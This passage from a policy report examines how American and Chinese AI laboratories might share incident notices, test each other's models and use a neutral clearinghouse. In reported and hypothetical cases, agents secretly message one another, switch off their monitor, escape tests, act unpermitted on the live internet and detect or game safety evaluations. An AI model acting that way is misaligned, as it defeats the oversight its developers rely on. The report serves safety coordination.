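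The advisory behind the American accusations of 8 September makes the conflict worse. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) urges American companies to compare suspicious activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The agencies say Chinese companies send their requests through many routes so that no single provider sees the pattern. Detection depends on hiding the warning signs that American companies share from the Chinese companies, so those companies can't be given access to the Forum's information on threats.

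The same advisory recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the copied data less valuable. This may be a reasonable defence, but an engineer at Moonshot AI who knew that American companies were deliberately giving her employer bad answers might wonder whether a vulnerability notice they sent through a safety channel was genuine.

China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and has promised countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies over it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A Chinese laboratory could not easily join a Forum that treats the practice as an attack.

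American laboratories can justify their efforts to prevent distillation on safety grounds. Meserole points out that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the result once a developer releases it openly. But Chinese laboratories have good reason to notice that these efforts also protect the American laboratories' commercial interests.

A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, or Chinese attempts to extract data. A separate bill from October 2026 would produce federal guidance on countering distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). American companies might soon have firmer legal support for warning each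 other about Chinese laboratories than for exchanging warnings with those laboratories.

Full membership of the Forum therefore looks unrealistic for now. The separate exchange that Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues suggested has better prospects, if it excludes distillation and customer information. The American laboratories could keep defending themselves through the Forum while a different team handled near misses. Starting with only Chinese companies that the advisory does not name, such as Tencent or Baidu, would be easier politically but would leave out the developers of the best-known open-weight models.

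### What a notice should contain

The laboratories could start from two existing formats for reporting incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a common reporting framework that covers what happened, what harm it did, whom it affected and what kind of AI system was involved. Governments can use it to compare incidents across industries and countries. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, records the date, the alleged developer and deployer, and those harmed. Researchers use it to find patterns in incidents.

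Neither format is designed for private warnings between competitors. Both focus on harm that has already occurred, so they are poorly suited to near misses. A laboratory receiving a notice mainly needs to know what to search for and whom it may tell. Most of the OECD's questions about industry and social impact can wait for the public record.

The table below shows how OpenAI might have filled in a shorter form in early June 2026. The events are real, but the wording and the terms of sharing are invented.

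| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Type of notice | Near miss. We know of no outside victim. |
| First seen | Late May 2026 |
| What happened | Agents in our tests began leaving messages for one another, which we had not expected. |
| Where | A server that stores software packages for test environments |
| What to check | Files that agents have written to your package store, and outside connections made during tests |
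| How sure we are | Certain that it happened. We do not yet know why. |
| What we have left out | The model's name and test scores, and the text of the messages |
| Software flaw involved | Not known. If we find one, we will report it to the maker first. |
| Permitted use | Safety and security only |
| Who may see it | The recipient's safety and security staff, and its own government |
| Earliest publication | 90 days from today, or sooner if we both agree |
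| Reply requested | Whether you have seen anything similar. Details are optional. |

For a model weakness, the sender would add the versions it had tested, how many attempts had succeeded, and whether anyone could still download the affected weights. For misuse, the sender would add the method and dates but no names. A field for what the sender has left out would save the recipient from guessing whether a gap was deliberate.

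If the planned standards body publishes its own incident form, a Chinese laboratory could fill it in without joining the body, as long as the form does not require it to accept American rules on distillation. Asking engineers from Zhipu or Alibaba to comment on a draft would take little effort and would partly address the Chinese complaint about frameworks that Americans write alone.

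## Could American and Chinese laboratories test each other's models?

CAISI regularly tests Chinese models without asking their developers, because anyone can download the weights. But no American or Chinese laboratory has publicly agreed to let a laboratory from the other country test its models. Such agreements could differ in how much access each side gives and what each side must accept without checking.

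| Arrangement | What the two sides agree | Access | What they must trust | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided testing | Nothing | Whatever the public can use | The tester's honesty | CAISI's tests of Chinese models |
| Parallel testing | A common method | None, since each side tests its own models | That the other side tried hard and published bad results too | None between the two countries |
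| Reciprocal testing | Access, and rules for using it | Each side uses the other's model | That the tester will not copy the model or leak its weaknesses | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 |
| Joint testing | One exercise, with shared tasks and results | Both teams work on the same model | That the other team will protect shared methods | Britain and the United States on Kimi K3 in 2026 |

Parallel testing requires more trust than it might seem to. A laboratory has a commercial interest in its own model scoring low on dangerous skills, and it can get a low score by putting little effort into the tests.

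### Tests without permission

The most detailed recent test of a Chinese model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models. CAISI tried publicly available attacks for hijacking AI agents, but none succeeded.

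Testers can work quickly when they don't have to negotiate. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later, before the weights were public, UK AISI and CAISI published results on its hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network that no one was defending, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

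The two institutes tested Kimi K3 quickly, but they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. With Moonshot's cooperation, they might have had the weights earlier and run the remaining tests.

Chinese institutions also run their own tests. According to QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a copy of a Foreign Affairs article, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed 18 models in seven risk areas in July 2025. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers models from both countries. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has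 invited Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments.

Singer notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results of the Shanghai laboratory's tests for extreme risks were similar to his own company's. This unplanned comparison is the closest the two countries have come to parallel testing. It is encouraging, but one executive's general impression is much weaker evidence than two sets of scores from the same test. To get those, the two sides would need a common method. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that governments and companies from both countries discuss standards for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An existing body such as the International Organization for Standardization could host the discussion.

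### What OpenAI and Anthropic tried

The best example of reciprocal testing involves two American rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, which each ran safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025. They looked for invented facts and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they hoped to find problems that each company had missed in testing its own models. Dataconomy reports that each company gave the other access to versions with reduced safeguards. Otherwise a filter might have blocked a request before the tester could see how the model itself would respond.

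Each company published both strengths and weaknesses it found in the other's models. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. In one of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Whether Claude or o3 did better depends on how heavily one penalises declining to answer compared with answering wrongly.

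In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly signed a more formal agreement, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese account of that story, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have tested only models that the other already sold. Both guaranteed not to keep the other's data. The plan reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it "for unknown reasons", according to a news summary quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

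Ehsan guesses at three reasons the companies stopped testing each other's models. Testing would show a competitor where a model is weak, give it outputs to use for distillation, and create a written record of warnings that could hurt a company in court. The last reason seems the most likely, because a binding contract would have involved lawyers, who worry about written warnings. Secrecy alone does not explain why the companies stopped, since each could already study the other's products much as any customer could, and in 2025 they had shared versions with reduced safeguards.

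Elon Musk has since proposed a broader version. In July 2026 he suggested that leading companies hold a safety call every few weeks and that rivals review each other's models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He returned to the idea in September, and Eastmoney, a Chinese financial site, reports that he called China's participation indispensable. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not include unreleased models even in the contract they were negotiating with each other, so they are unlikely to offer Alibaba or DeepSeek that access first.

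### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have found joint testing easier, probably because they don't sell competing products. The American and British institutes had already tested unreleased models together before they worked on Kimi K3. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an alliance of government testing bodies. NIST lists a publication of the network's key practices and open questions, and UK AISI reports that the network later met in Seoul to continue work on best practice. China was not among the ten founding members in 2024, and no Chinese institute took part in the first joint exercises.

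A Chinese laboratory could still follow the network's published practices, which might be the easiest way to begin parallel testing. It would not have to join an alliance led by Western governments, and American laboratories would not have to give it access to anything.

Joint tests also need physical precautions, as UK AISI learned when a model it was testing acted without permission on the live internet. Two laboratories testing hacking skills together should keep the model on machines with no internet connection and have an emergency line ready in case this isolation fails.

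### Why honest testers get different scores

Suppose two testers give the same model 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 20 of them, solves another 40 half the time, and solves 10 more only if it has a long time to work. It cannot solve the remaining 30.

Tester A allows one short attempt at each task. The model solves the 20 easy tasks and about half of the 40 uncertain ones, so it scores 40%.

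Tester B allows three long attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The model has a one in eight chance of failing an uncertain task three times in a row, so it solves about 35 of the 40. It also solves the 20 easy tasks and the 10 slow ones, for a score of 65%.

Both testers are honest, but their laboratories would reach opposite decisions if they had agreed to add safeguards to any model scoring over 50%. Tester B's figure is more useful for judging danger, because a determined attacker can also try three times. Tester A's figure is a better guide to how often the model would succeed for a customer who tries once. The testers could find the cause of the difference if both published the outcome and length of every attempt, since B could then count only first attempts that finished within A's time limit.

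Testers also have to agree on several other choices, including the wording of the prompt. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt only told the model how to lay out its answer. A rival tester who did not know about it could easily underrate the model.

Test results can also depend heavily on the language used. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American tester working only in English and a Chinese tester working only in Chinese could therefore describe the same model very differently. Each side should test dangerous requests in both languages, since a model may refuse a request in one and answer it in the other.

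Agents also need software tools and a limit on how much work they may do, usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. CAISI notes that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits.

The choice of tasks caused one of the largest disagreements so far. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI thought it was eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of graduate-level science questions, where V4 Pro got 90% and Opus 4.6 got 91%. But on CAISI's private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

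This may be because V4 Pro really is worse at long programming tasks than at science questions, or because its developers trained it, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its figure more convincing than one based on benchmarks DeepSeek chose. But DeepSeek cannot inspect the private test, so it has to take CAISI's word that the test is fair.

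Even testers who try to keep everything the same can get different results. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks based on flaws in the software that runs Chrome. In the joint report on Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. It is unclear why the scores differ. The difference matters little for judging GLM-5.2, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points between American and Chinese results.

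Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from having almost none of this ability to nearly matching American models within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model detected the test. Tests written by a rival might help, because they would look less like those the developer used in training.

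### Agreeing on a test without sharing dangerous questions

The questions in a good test of biological weapons skills should not be published, and the answers are even more dangerous. American and Chinese testers could still agree on the type of question, its difficulty, how to score an answer and how many attempts to allow. Each side would then write its own questions and keep them private. The Foreign Affairs article similarly recommends that the two countries discuss how to run safety tests without sharing the content. It also suggests using harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. For example, researchers could measure whether a model helps a novice complete a safe laboratory procedure that requires similar skills to a dangerous one.

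Two private tests may not be equally hard. CAISI already deals with a similar problem when it combines scores from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Switching from one task to a harder one therefore reduces every model's odds of success by the same factor.

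Two laboratories could use this to compare their private tests without showing each other the questions. They would first run both tests on a reference model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2. Suppose it solves 50% of the American questions (odds of 1 to 1) and 75% of the Chinese ones (odds of 3 to 1). If the questions within each test are about equally hard, a model's odds of solving a Chinese question should be about three times its odds of solving an American one. A new model that solves 90% of the Chinese questions (odds of 9 to 1) should therefore solve about 75% of the American ones (odds of 3 to 1). In practice the laboratories would want several reference models. The comparison would fail if one test were mostly about viruses and the other about toxins, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

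Each side would also want to know that the other had not swapped in easier questions afterwards. Before the test, each could publish a digital fingerprint of its question file. Adding random text to the file first would prevent anyone from working out the questions from the fingerprint, and any later edit to the file would change the fingerprint. In a dispute, an inspector whom both sides accept could check the original file.

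The remaining problem is where to run the test. A tester who downloads an open-weight model can ask it anything in private, but questions for a closed model go to the developer's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to rely on promises not to keep each other's data, but Alibaba and OpenAI probably would not do so for questions about pathogens. The laboratories could instead put the model and the questions in a sealed computing environment that neither controls and that releases only the scores. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for studying data and models without seeing them directly, so the American side may already have a partner for building such an environment.

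Some tests do not have this problem. A test of whether an agent leaves its sandbox, hides its actions or resists a shutdown order contains no information on how to make a weapon, so the two sides could share it in full. Loss of control would therefore be an easier subject for a first exchange than biology. It is also the area where Concordia AI found that safety had stagnated.

### What a deal would add for each side

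American testers can already download Chinese models, so their main reason to give anything in return for permission would be to test the models before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. If American testers had found a serious problem then, Z.ai could have delayed the release further.

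American testers would also learn more about how Chinese companies protect their customers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without filters, as a user who downloads the weights might. When testing safeguards, it ran the American models with their developers' filters on. This is a fair way to measure what a criminal could do with each model. But Z.ai may have filters on its service that CAISI did not test, and CAISI acknowledges that tests through that service might give different results. With Z.ai's help, CAISI could report results for both the downloaded model and the service.

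A Chinese laboratory would gain more from this testing than an American one, because American companies restrict access to their closed models in China. It could see dangerous abilities in American models months before its own models reached the same level, and use that time to prepare safeguards. It could also check American safety claims that it currently has to accept or ignore.

The exchange is therefore uneven. OpenAI would give access that it has deliberately refused, and in return would get an early look at a model it could download two weeks later. The American government also accuses several of the most likely Chinese partners of distillation, which makes the exchange more uneven.

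A cap on the number of requests would reduce this worry. CAISI's test of safeguards against hacking uses 30 malicious requests and 30 public jailbreaks. Trying every request on its own and then with every jailbreak takes 930 queries. That is enough for a useful safety test, but training a competing model would normally need far more material. The American laboratory could also offer for testing only models it already sells, with the usual safeguards in place. A cap would not settle the harder question of whether the testing methods themselves would help a rival.

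If even capped access is too much, the American laboratory could run tests written by Chinese researchers and return complete transcripts, though the Chinese side would have to trust that it had received all of them. This would work best for tests of loss of control, where the American laboratory could safely see the questions. In return, Chinese laboratories could offer access to their weights before release. This agreement would be less impressive than full reciprocal testing, but the American side would give up much less for early access.

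### Are tests of a rival's models propaganda?

Chinese laboratories have some reason to think so. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Alongside its security tests, CAISI measured how widely people had adopted the models and how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Those results may interest American officials but have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

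The institute's mandate also gives Chinese companies good reason not to treat it as neutral. It has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

However, a tester with political motives can still measure accurately, and CAISI has published several results that favor Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but by May 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and that V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. CAISI published its token limits and settings, so DeepSeek or Z.ai could repeat the tests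 that use public questions.

The distortion comes more from how people use the results. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The Foreign Affairs article still cited that figure in April 2026 as evidence that Chinese models are particularly vulnerable. Three months later, CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of the public attacks it tried. The 2025 figure was probably accurate for the model CAISI tested, but it had become a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

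Chinese state media also select results that suit them. On 20 July 2026, the state newspaper China Daily covered Kimi K3 favourably in *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (贺, 2026). Three days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model was well behind the best American models at hacking. Both accounts could be correct if they describe different skills.

Reciprocal testing would discourage misuse of results a little, because each laboratory would know that its rival could publish something embarrassing in return. It would also help if the developer saw the results first and had two weeks to point out errors or fix a problem. Each result should name the exact version of the model and the date of the test. The tester should also publish the developer's reply next to the scores. Neither laboratory could stop a minister from boasting about the results, but anyone who looked up the scores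 would then see the reply too.

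## Could a neutral intermediary carry the information?

A neutral intermediary could probably pass accounts of near misses between American and Chinese laboratories, but it would be too slow for most emergencies. No existing body is clearly suited to the role. A new office in Singapore seems the best option, provided it kept very little of the information it received.

A laboratory may tell a third party things it would never tell a rival. An American laboratory that wrote to Moonshot AI would be dealing with a company the US government accuses of distillation, and a Moonshot engineer who replied might have to explain the contact to her superiors. If both wrote to a clearinghouse instead, neither would deal directly with the other. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) warn in *International AI safety dialogues* that outsiders may see contact between the two sides as improper engagement with an adversary,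 but they think involving third countries makes this less likely.

Laboratories in both countries have incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) adds Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the list of models that went beyond the intended scope of their safety tests in the summer of 2026.

A clearinghouse would also require fewer agreements than direct channels. Three American and four Chinese laboratories would have to sign 12 agreements to connect every cross-border pair, but only seven if each signed with a clearinghouse. And if two laboratories each reported one odd event, the clearinghouse might notice that the events were similar.

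### A report's path through the clearinghouse

Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that an agent in one of its tests has switched off the program monitoring it, apparently to free memory for its task. The laboratory encrypts a report, signs it with a key it registered when it joined, and sends it to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse records the time and assigns a case number, which its staff use from then on instead of the laboratory's name.

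Two analysts then try to verify the report. They check the signature, call the laboratory's registered number, and ask for the part of the log that shows the monitor stopping. They can't rule out a forged log, but they can run a similar test on an open-weight model to see if it behaves the same way. When they send the notice, they should state whether they reproduced the behaviour or are relying on the laboratory's word.

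Next they remove anything that identifies the sender, such as the model's name, its test scores and the exact date. This is hard with so few laboratories. If the notice mentions that the agent wrote its notes in Chinese, readers can narrow the sender down to a handful of companies. *Incident reporting* proposes American and Chinese notices within 48 hours of an incident, which would include a model card (the developer's description of a model). A clearinghouse that promised anonymity would have to leave the card out.

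The analysts also remove hazardous detail. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Americans should probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. An analyst could likewise weigh how much each detail would add to safety against how much it would add to capability. For example, other laboratories need to know that an agent may stop its monitor when memory runs short, but they don't need the exact commands it used.

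The clearinghouse then decides who needs the notice. Every laboratory that tests agents should get this one, but details of a flaw in a commercial product should go only to its maker. Members should agree beforehand on the rules for choosing recipients, because an office that decided case by case would soon be accused of favouritism. The clearinghouse should send the notice to American and Chinese laboratories at the same time, in both languages.

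Finally, the clearinghouse files the edited notice and a list of who received it. Once the time for questions has passed, it destroys the original.

### How NASA persuades pilots to report their mistakes

Most of these steps come from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles airport in Virginia on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

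The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect and share such warnings. But according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to trust a system run by the agency that enforces the rules. So it paid NASA, which had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots, to run the system.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for people who report. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report that could identify anyone, or use one to punish a violation. It may still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it will not fine pilots or suspend their certificates if they can prove they reported it to NASA within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA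 had not found the same person in violation during the previous five years. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the person who filed it for clarification. They combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and destroy the originals. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to organisations that can.

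Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have filed more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA now usually receives over 10,000 a month. It has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The FAA said that, as of 2021, there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

Laboratories could fairly easily copy aviation's separation of the reporting office from the regulator, but not its immunity, because only the authorities in each country could promise not to punish a laboratory for what it reported. An office in Singapore could promise only to keep the report secret. The Hugging Face intrusion did real damage and may have broken the law, so under aviation's exclusions OpenAI's report would have gone to the authorities with its name attached. OpenAI's discovery in May that its agents were leaving each other messages would have been better suited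 to confidential reporting.

Aviation also has far more people, which makes a reporter harder to identify. NASA's system serves a single country, so the association through which nuclear operators share lessons across borders may be a closer precedent for cooperation between rivals.

### Proving later what a laboratory knew

A laboratory might want to be able to show later that it spotted a danger early, without telling anyone about the danger now. Aviation has a simple paper version of this. The top strip of NASA's form carries the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it, keeping no copy unless the report involves a crime or accident. The pilot can then prove that they reported a particular event, even though NASA no longer has a record of who filed the report.

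A laboratory could do something similar without handing over the report by using a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that could protect private test questions from later changes. Suppose that on 3 March it writes, "Our test agents can switch off their monitor." It adds some random characters and sends the clearinghouse only the hash of the whole text. The clearinghouse publishes the hash with the date.

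In September the laboratory reveals the sentence and the random characters. Anyone can then check that they match the hash published in March. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the laboratory cannot change the text afterwards. The laboratory could also commit to the date, the behaviour and the method separately, then reveal the first two and keep the method secret.

An American and a Chinese laboratory could make an exchange of near misses fairer by each committing to its monthly list before seeing the other's. Neither could then shorten its list after finding that the other had sent very little.

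A commitment proves only that the text existed by a certain date, not that it is true. A laboratory could commit to two contradictory statements and later reveal the more flattering one. The clearinghouse could discourage this by numbering each laboratory's commitments and publishing the total. The lawyers may object more strongly, since a commitment showing that a laboratory knew about a danger in March could be used against it if it did nothing until September. A court with jurisdiction over the laboratory could order it to reveal the text.

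### Who could do the job?

The clearinghouse needs staff who can read an agent's logs and reproduce its behaviour. Washington and Beijing must both tolerate it, or their laboratories will not use it. It must protect its files from spies and subpoenas, and send notices quickly enough for them to be useful. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Acceptance in both capitals | Protection of files | Speed |
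|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean body | Good | Fair | Fair | Good, with night staff |
| Private mediators | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Concordia AI | Good | Poor for confidential reports | Poor | Fair |
| University centre | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| United Nations body | Fair | Poor in Washington | Good against courts, uncertain against spies | Poor |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unproven | Poor in Washington | Poor for American laboratories | Unproven |

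Some proposals call for a neutral body without naming one. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls for "some neutral technical standards body" to set standards for reducing AI risks, and for authorised auditors to test models against them. Others rely on government offices. *Incident reporting* would use each country's existing secure contact points, and ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends that NIST, the American standards agency, host a confidential domestic hub because NIST is not a regulator. NIST would be a poor host for Chinese reports, since it also houses CAISI, whose tasks include assessing "adversary" systems.

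**Singapore** has the strongest case. Guest and colleagues name it, along with Switzerland, as a fairly neutral place to hold dialogues. It has its own AI safety institute and shares Beijing's time zone. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, quotes Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, telling a forum on China in September: "We need communication channels that remain open, even when competition is intense." Tan was calling for agreements between countries, not offering to carry reports between companies. But he also compared Singapore's future in AI to its role in finance, where companies from many countries trust it enough to do business there, and a clearinghouse would fit that ambition well.

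Singapore's neutrality has limits, though. On 1 December 2026, CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* reported that an American official, Jacob Helberg, was "very impressed" with the country's cooperation on new export controls. That would help a Singaporean office's standing in Washington but might hurt it in Beijing.

**Private mediators** such as the Shaikh Group, which organised the Geneva talks of 2023, know how to keep a conversation discreet. But they would have to hire engineers and build a secure office almost from scratch, and they have no special protection from the courts. They might be more useful negotiating the clearinghouse's rules than running it.

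Concordia AI already follows Chinese laboratories' safety work closely and has briefed OpenAI's staff. It could start translating and explaining public findings immediately. But it is based in Beijing, so American laboratories would have to assume that the Chinese authorities could demand any confidential report it held. Chinese laboratories would have the same concern about the American authorities if the intermediary were an American non-profit.

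**University centres** have the technical skill, and academics are used to working with foreign colleagues, but they are less used to responding to urgent alerts at night. Courts can also override their promises of confidentiality. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed interviews about the conflict in Northern Ireland that Boston College had promised to keep confidential, and judges made the college hand some of them over. Guest and colleagues add that the Chinese government probably has more political influence over its universities than the American government has over its own.

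**A United Nations body** would have the best legal protection, because a treaty shields the UN's files from search and seizure. But it would have far more trouble with the US government. According to Roytburg, President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The UN's existing AI bodies also do different work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-member scientific panel whose leaders declined to recommend policies for fear of politicising its evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together all 193 member states, has a mandate to meet only once more. One expert quoted in the article saw coordinating existing institutions as the UN's most plausible role. On that view, the UN might endorse a clearinghouse that somebody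 else ran.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body created by China, might seem suited to this role. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as independent and open to wide consultation, with the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

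The organisation is still taking shape. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to approve it and that there were 38 founding members by then. China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and on building up AI skills and resources in developing countries. That is a reasonable purpose, but it would not require the staff or secure systems that a clearinghouse would need.

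Some experts in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the organisation more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had no Western participants and few African ones. The criticism about African participation seems unfair, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African countries among the original signatories.

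The lack of Western members is the bigger obstacle to carrying reports from American laboratories. The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran joined on 31 July. An American laboratory's lawyers would almost certainly refuse to send security information to such a body in Shanghai. But many people in its member countries will probably run Chinese open-weight models, and the body could still collect the problems they find and pass them to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

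### The costs of a go-between

A clearinghouse that followed NASA's timetable might take a week to send a notice. That is acceptable for a near miss but too slow to stop an agent that is already inside another company's servers, so laboratories would still need direct emergency contacts. The clearinghouse could still forward a victim's query about an unknown agent to every laboratory within minutes, as a government desk could, and leave verification until later.

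A clearinghouse would also give spies one place to look for every laboratory's embarrassing mistakes. It could reduce the damage from a theft by refusing working attacks and destroying original reports. It could go further and keep only hashes of the originals, leaving the full text with the laboratory that wrote it. But spies could still steal any reports awaiting analysis.

Removing details could also make recipients slower to act on a report. Anthropic searched its old tests in July 2026 after OpenAI had publicly admitted what its agents had done. An anonymous notice that "a laboratory" had seen agents escape might have sat in a queue. Recipients would also want to ask questions. The clearinghouse could relay them under the case number, but each answer would give readers another clue to the sender's identity.

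It is also doubtful that anyone can be neutral between these two governments. Karson and Koh prefer a line with only two parties partly because a third brings its own agenda. Either government could pressure the intermediary's host country or tell its own laboratories to stop reporting. Funding from several countries and staff from both sides would help a little, although each side might suspect the other's staff of spying.

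Alternatively, an American office could collect and edit reports from American laboratories, a Chinese office could do the same in China, and the two could exchange only the edited notices. Each laboratory would then have to trust only an office in its own country. The United States may already have the beginnings of such an office, since an executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. CnAISDA could perhaps fill the role in China. Two such offices would be easier to start than a neutral body in Singapore, but nobody outside an office could tell whether it had removed a detail to protect a laboratory's name or to keep the other country from learning something important.

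## What do earlier exchanges between rivals' technical experts show?

Experts from rival countries have exchanged safety knowledge about nuclear weapons, which governments guard far more closely than AI models. The exchanges worked when the subject was narrow, the people knew each other and both governments were willing to defend the contact. American and Chinese weapons laboratories lost that political support in 1999, and their direct programme has never resumed. The closest precedent for AI companies is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members have shared lessons from accidents since 1989, though, unlike AI companies, they seldom compete for customers.

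| Exchange | Parties | What they shared | What it achieved | How it ended |
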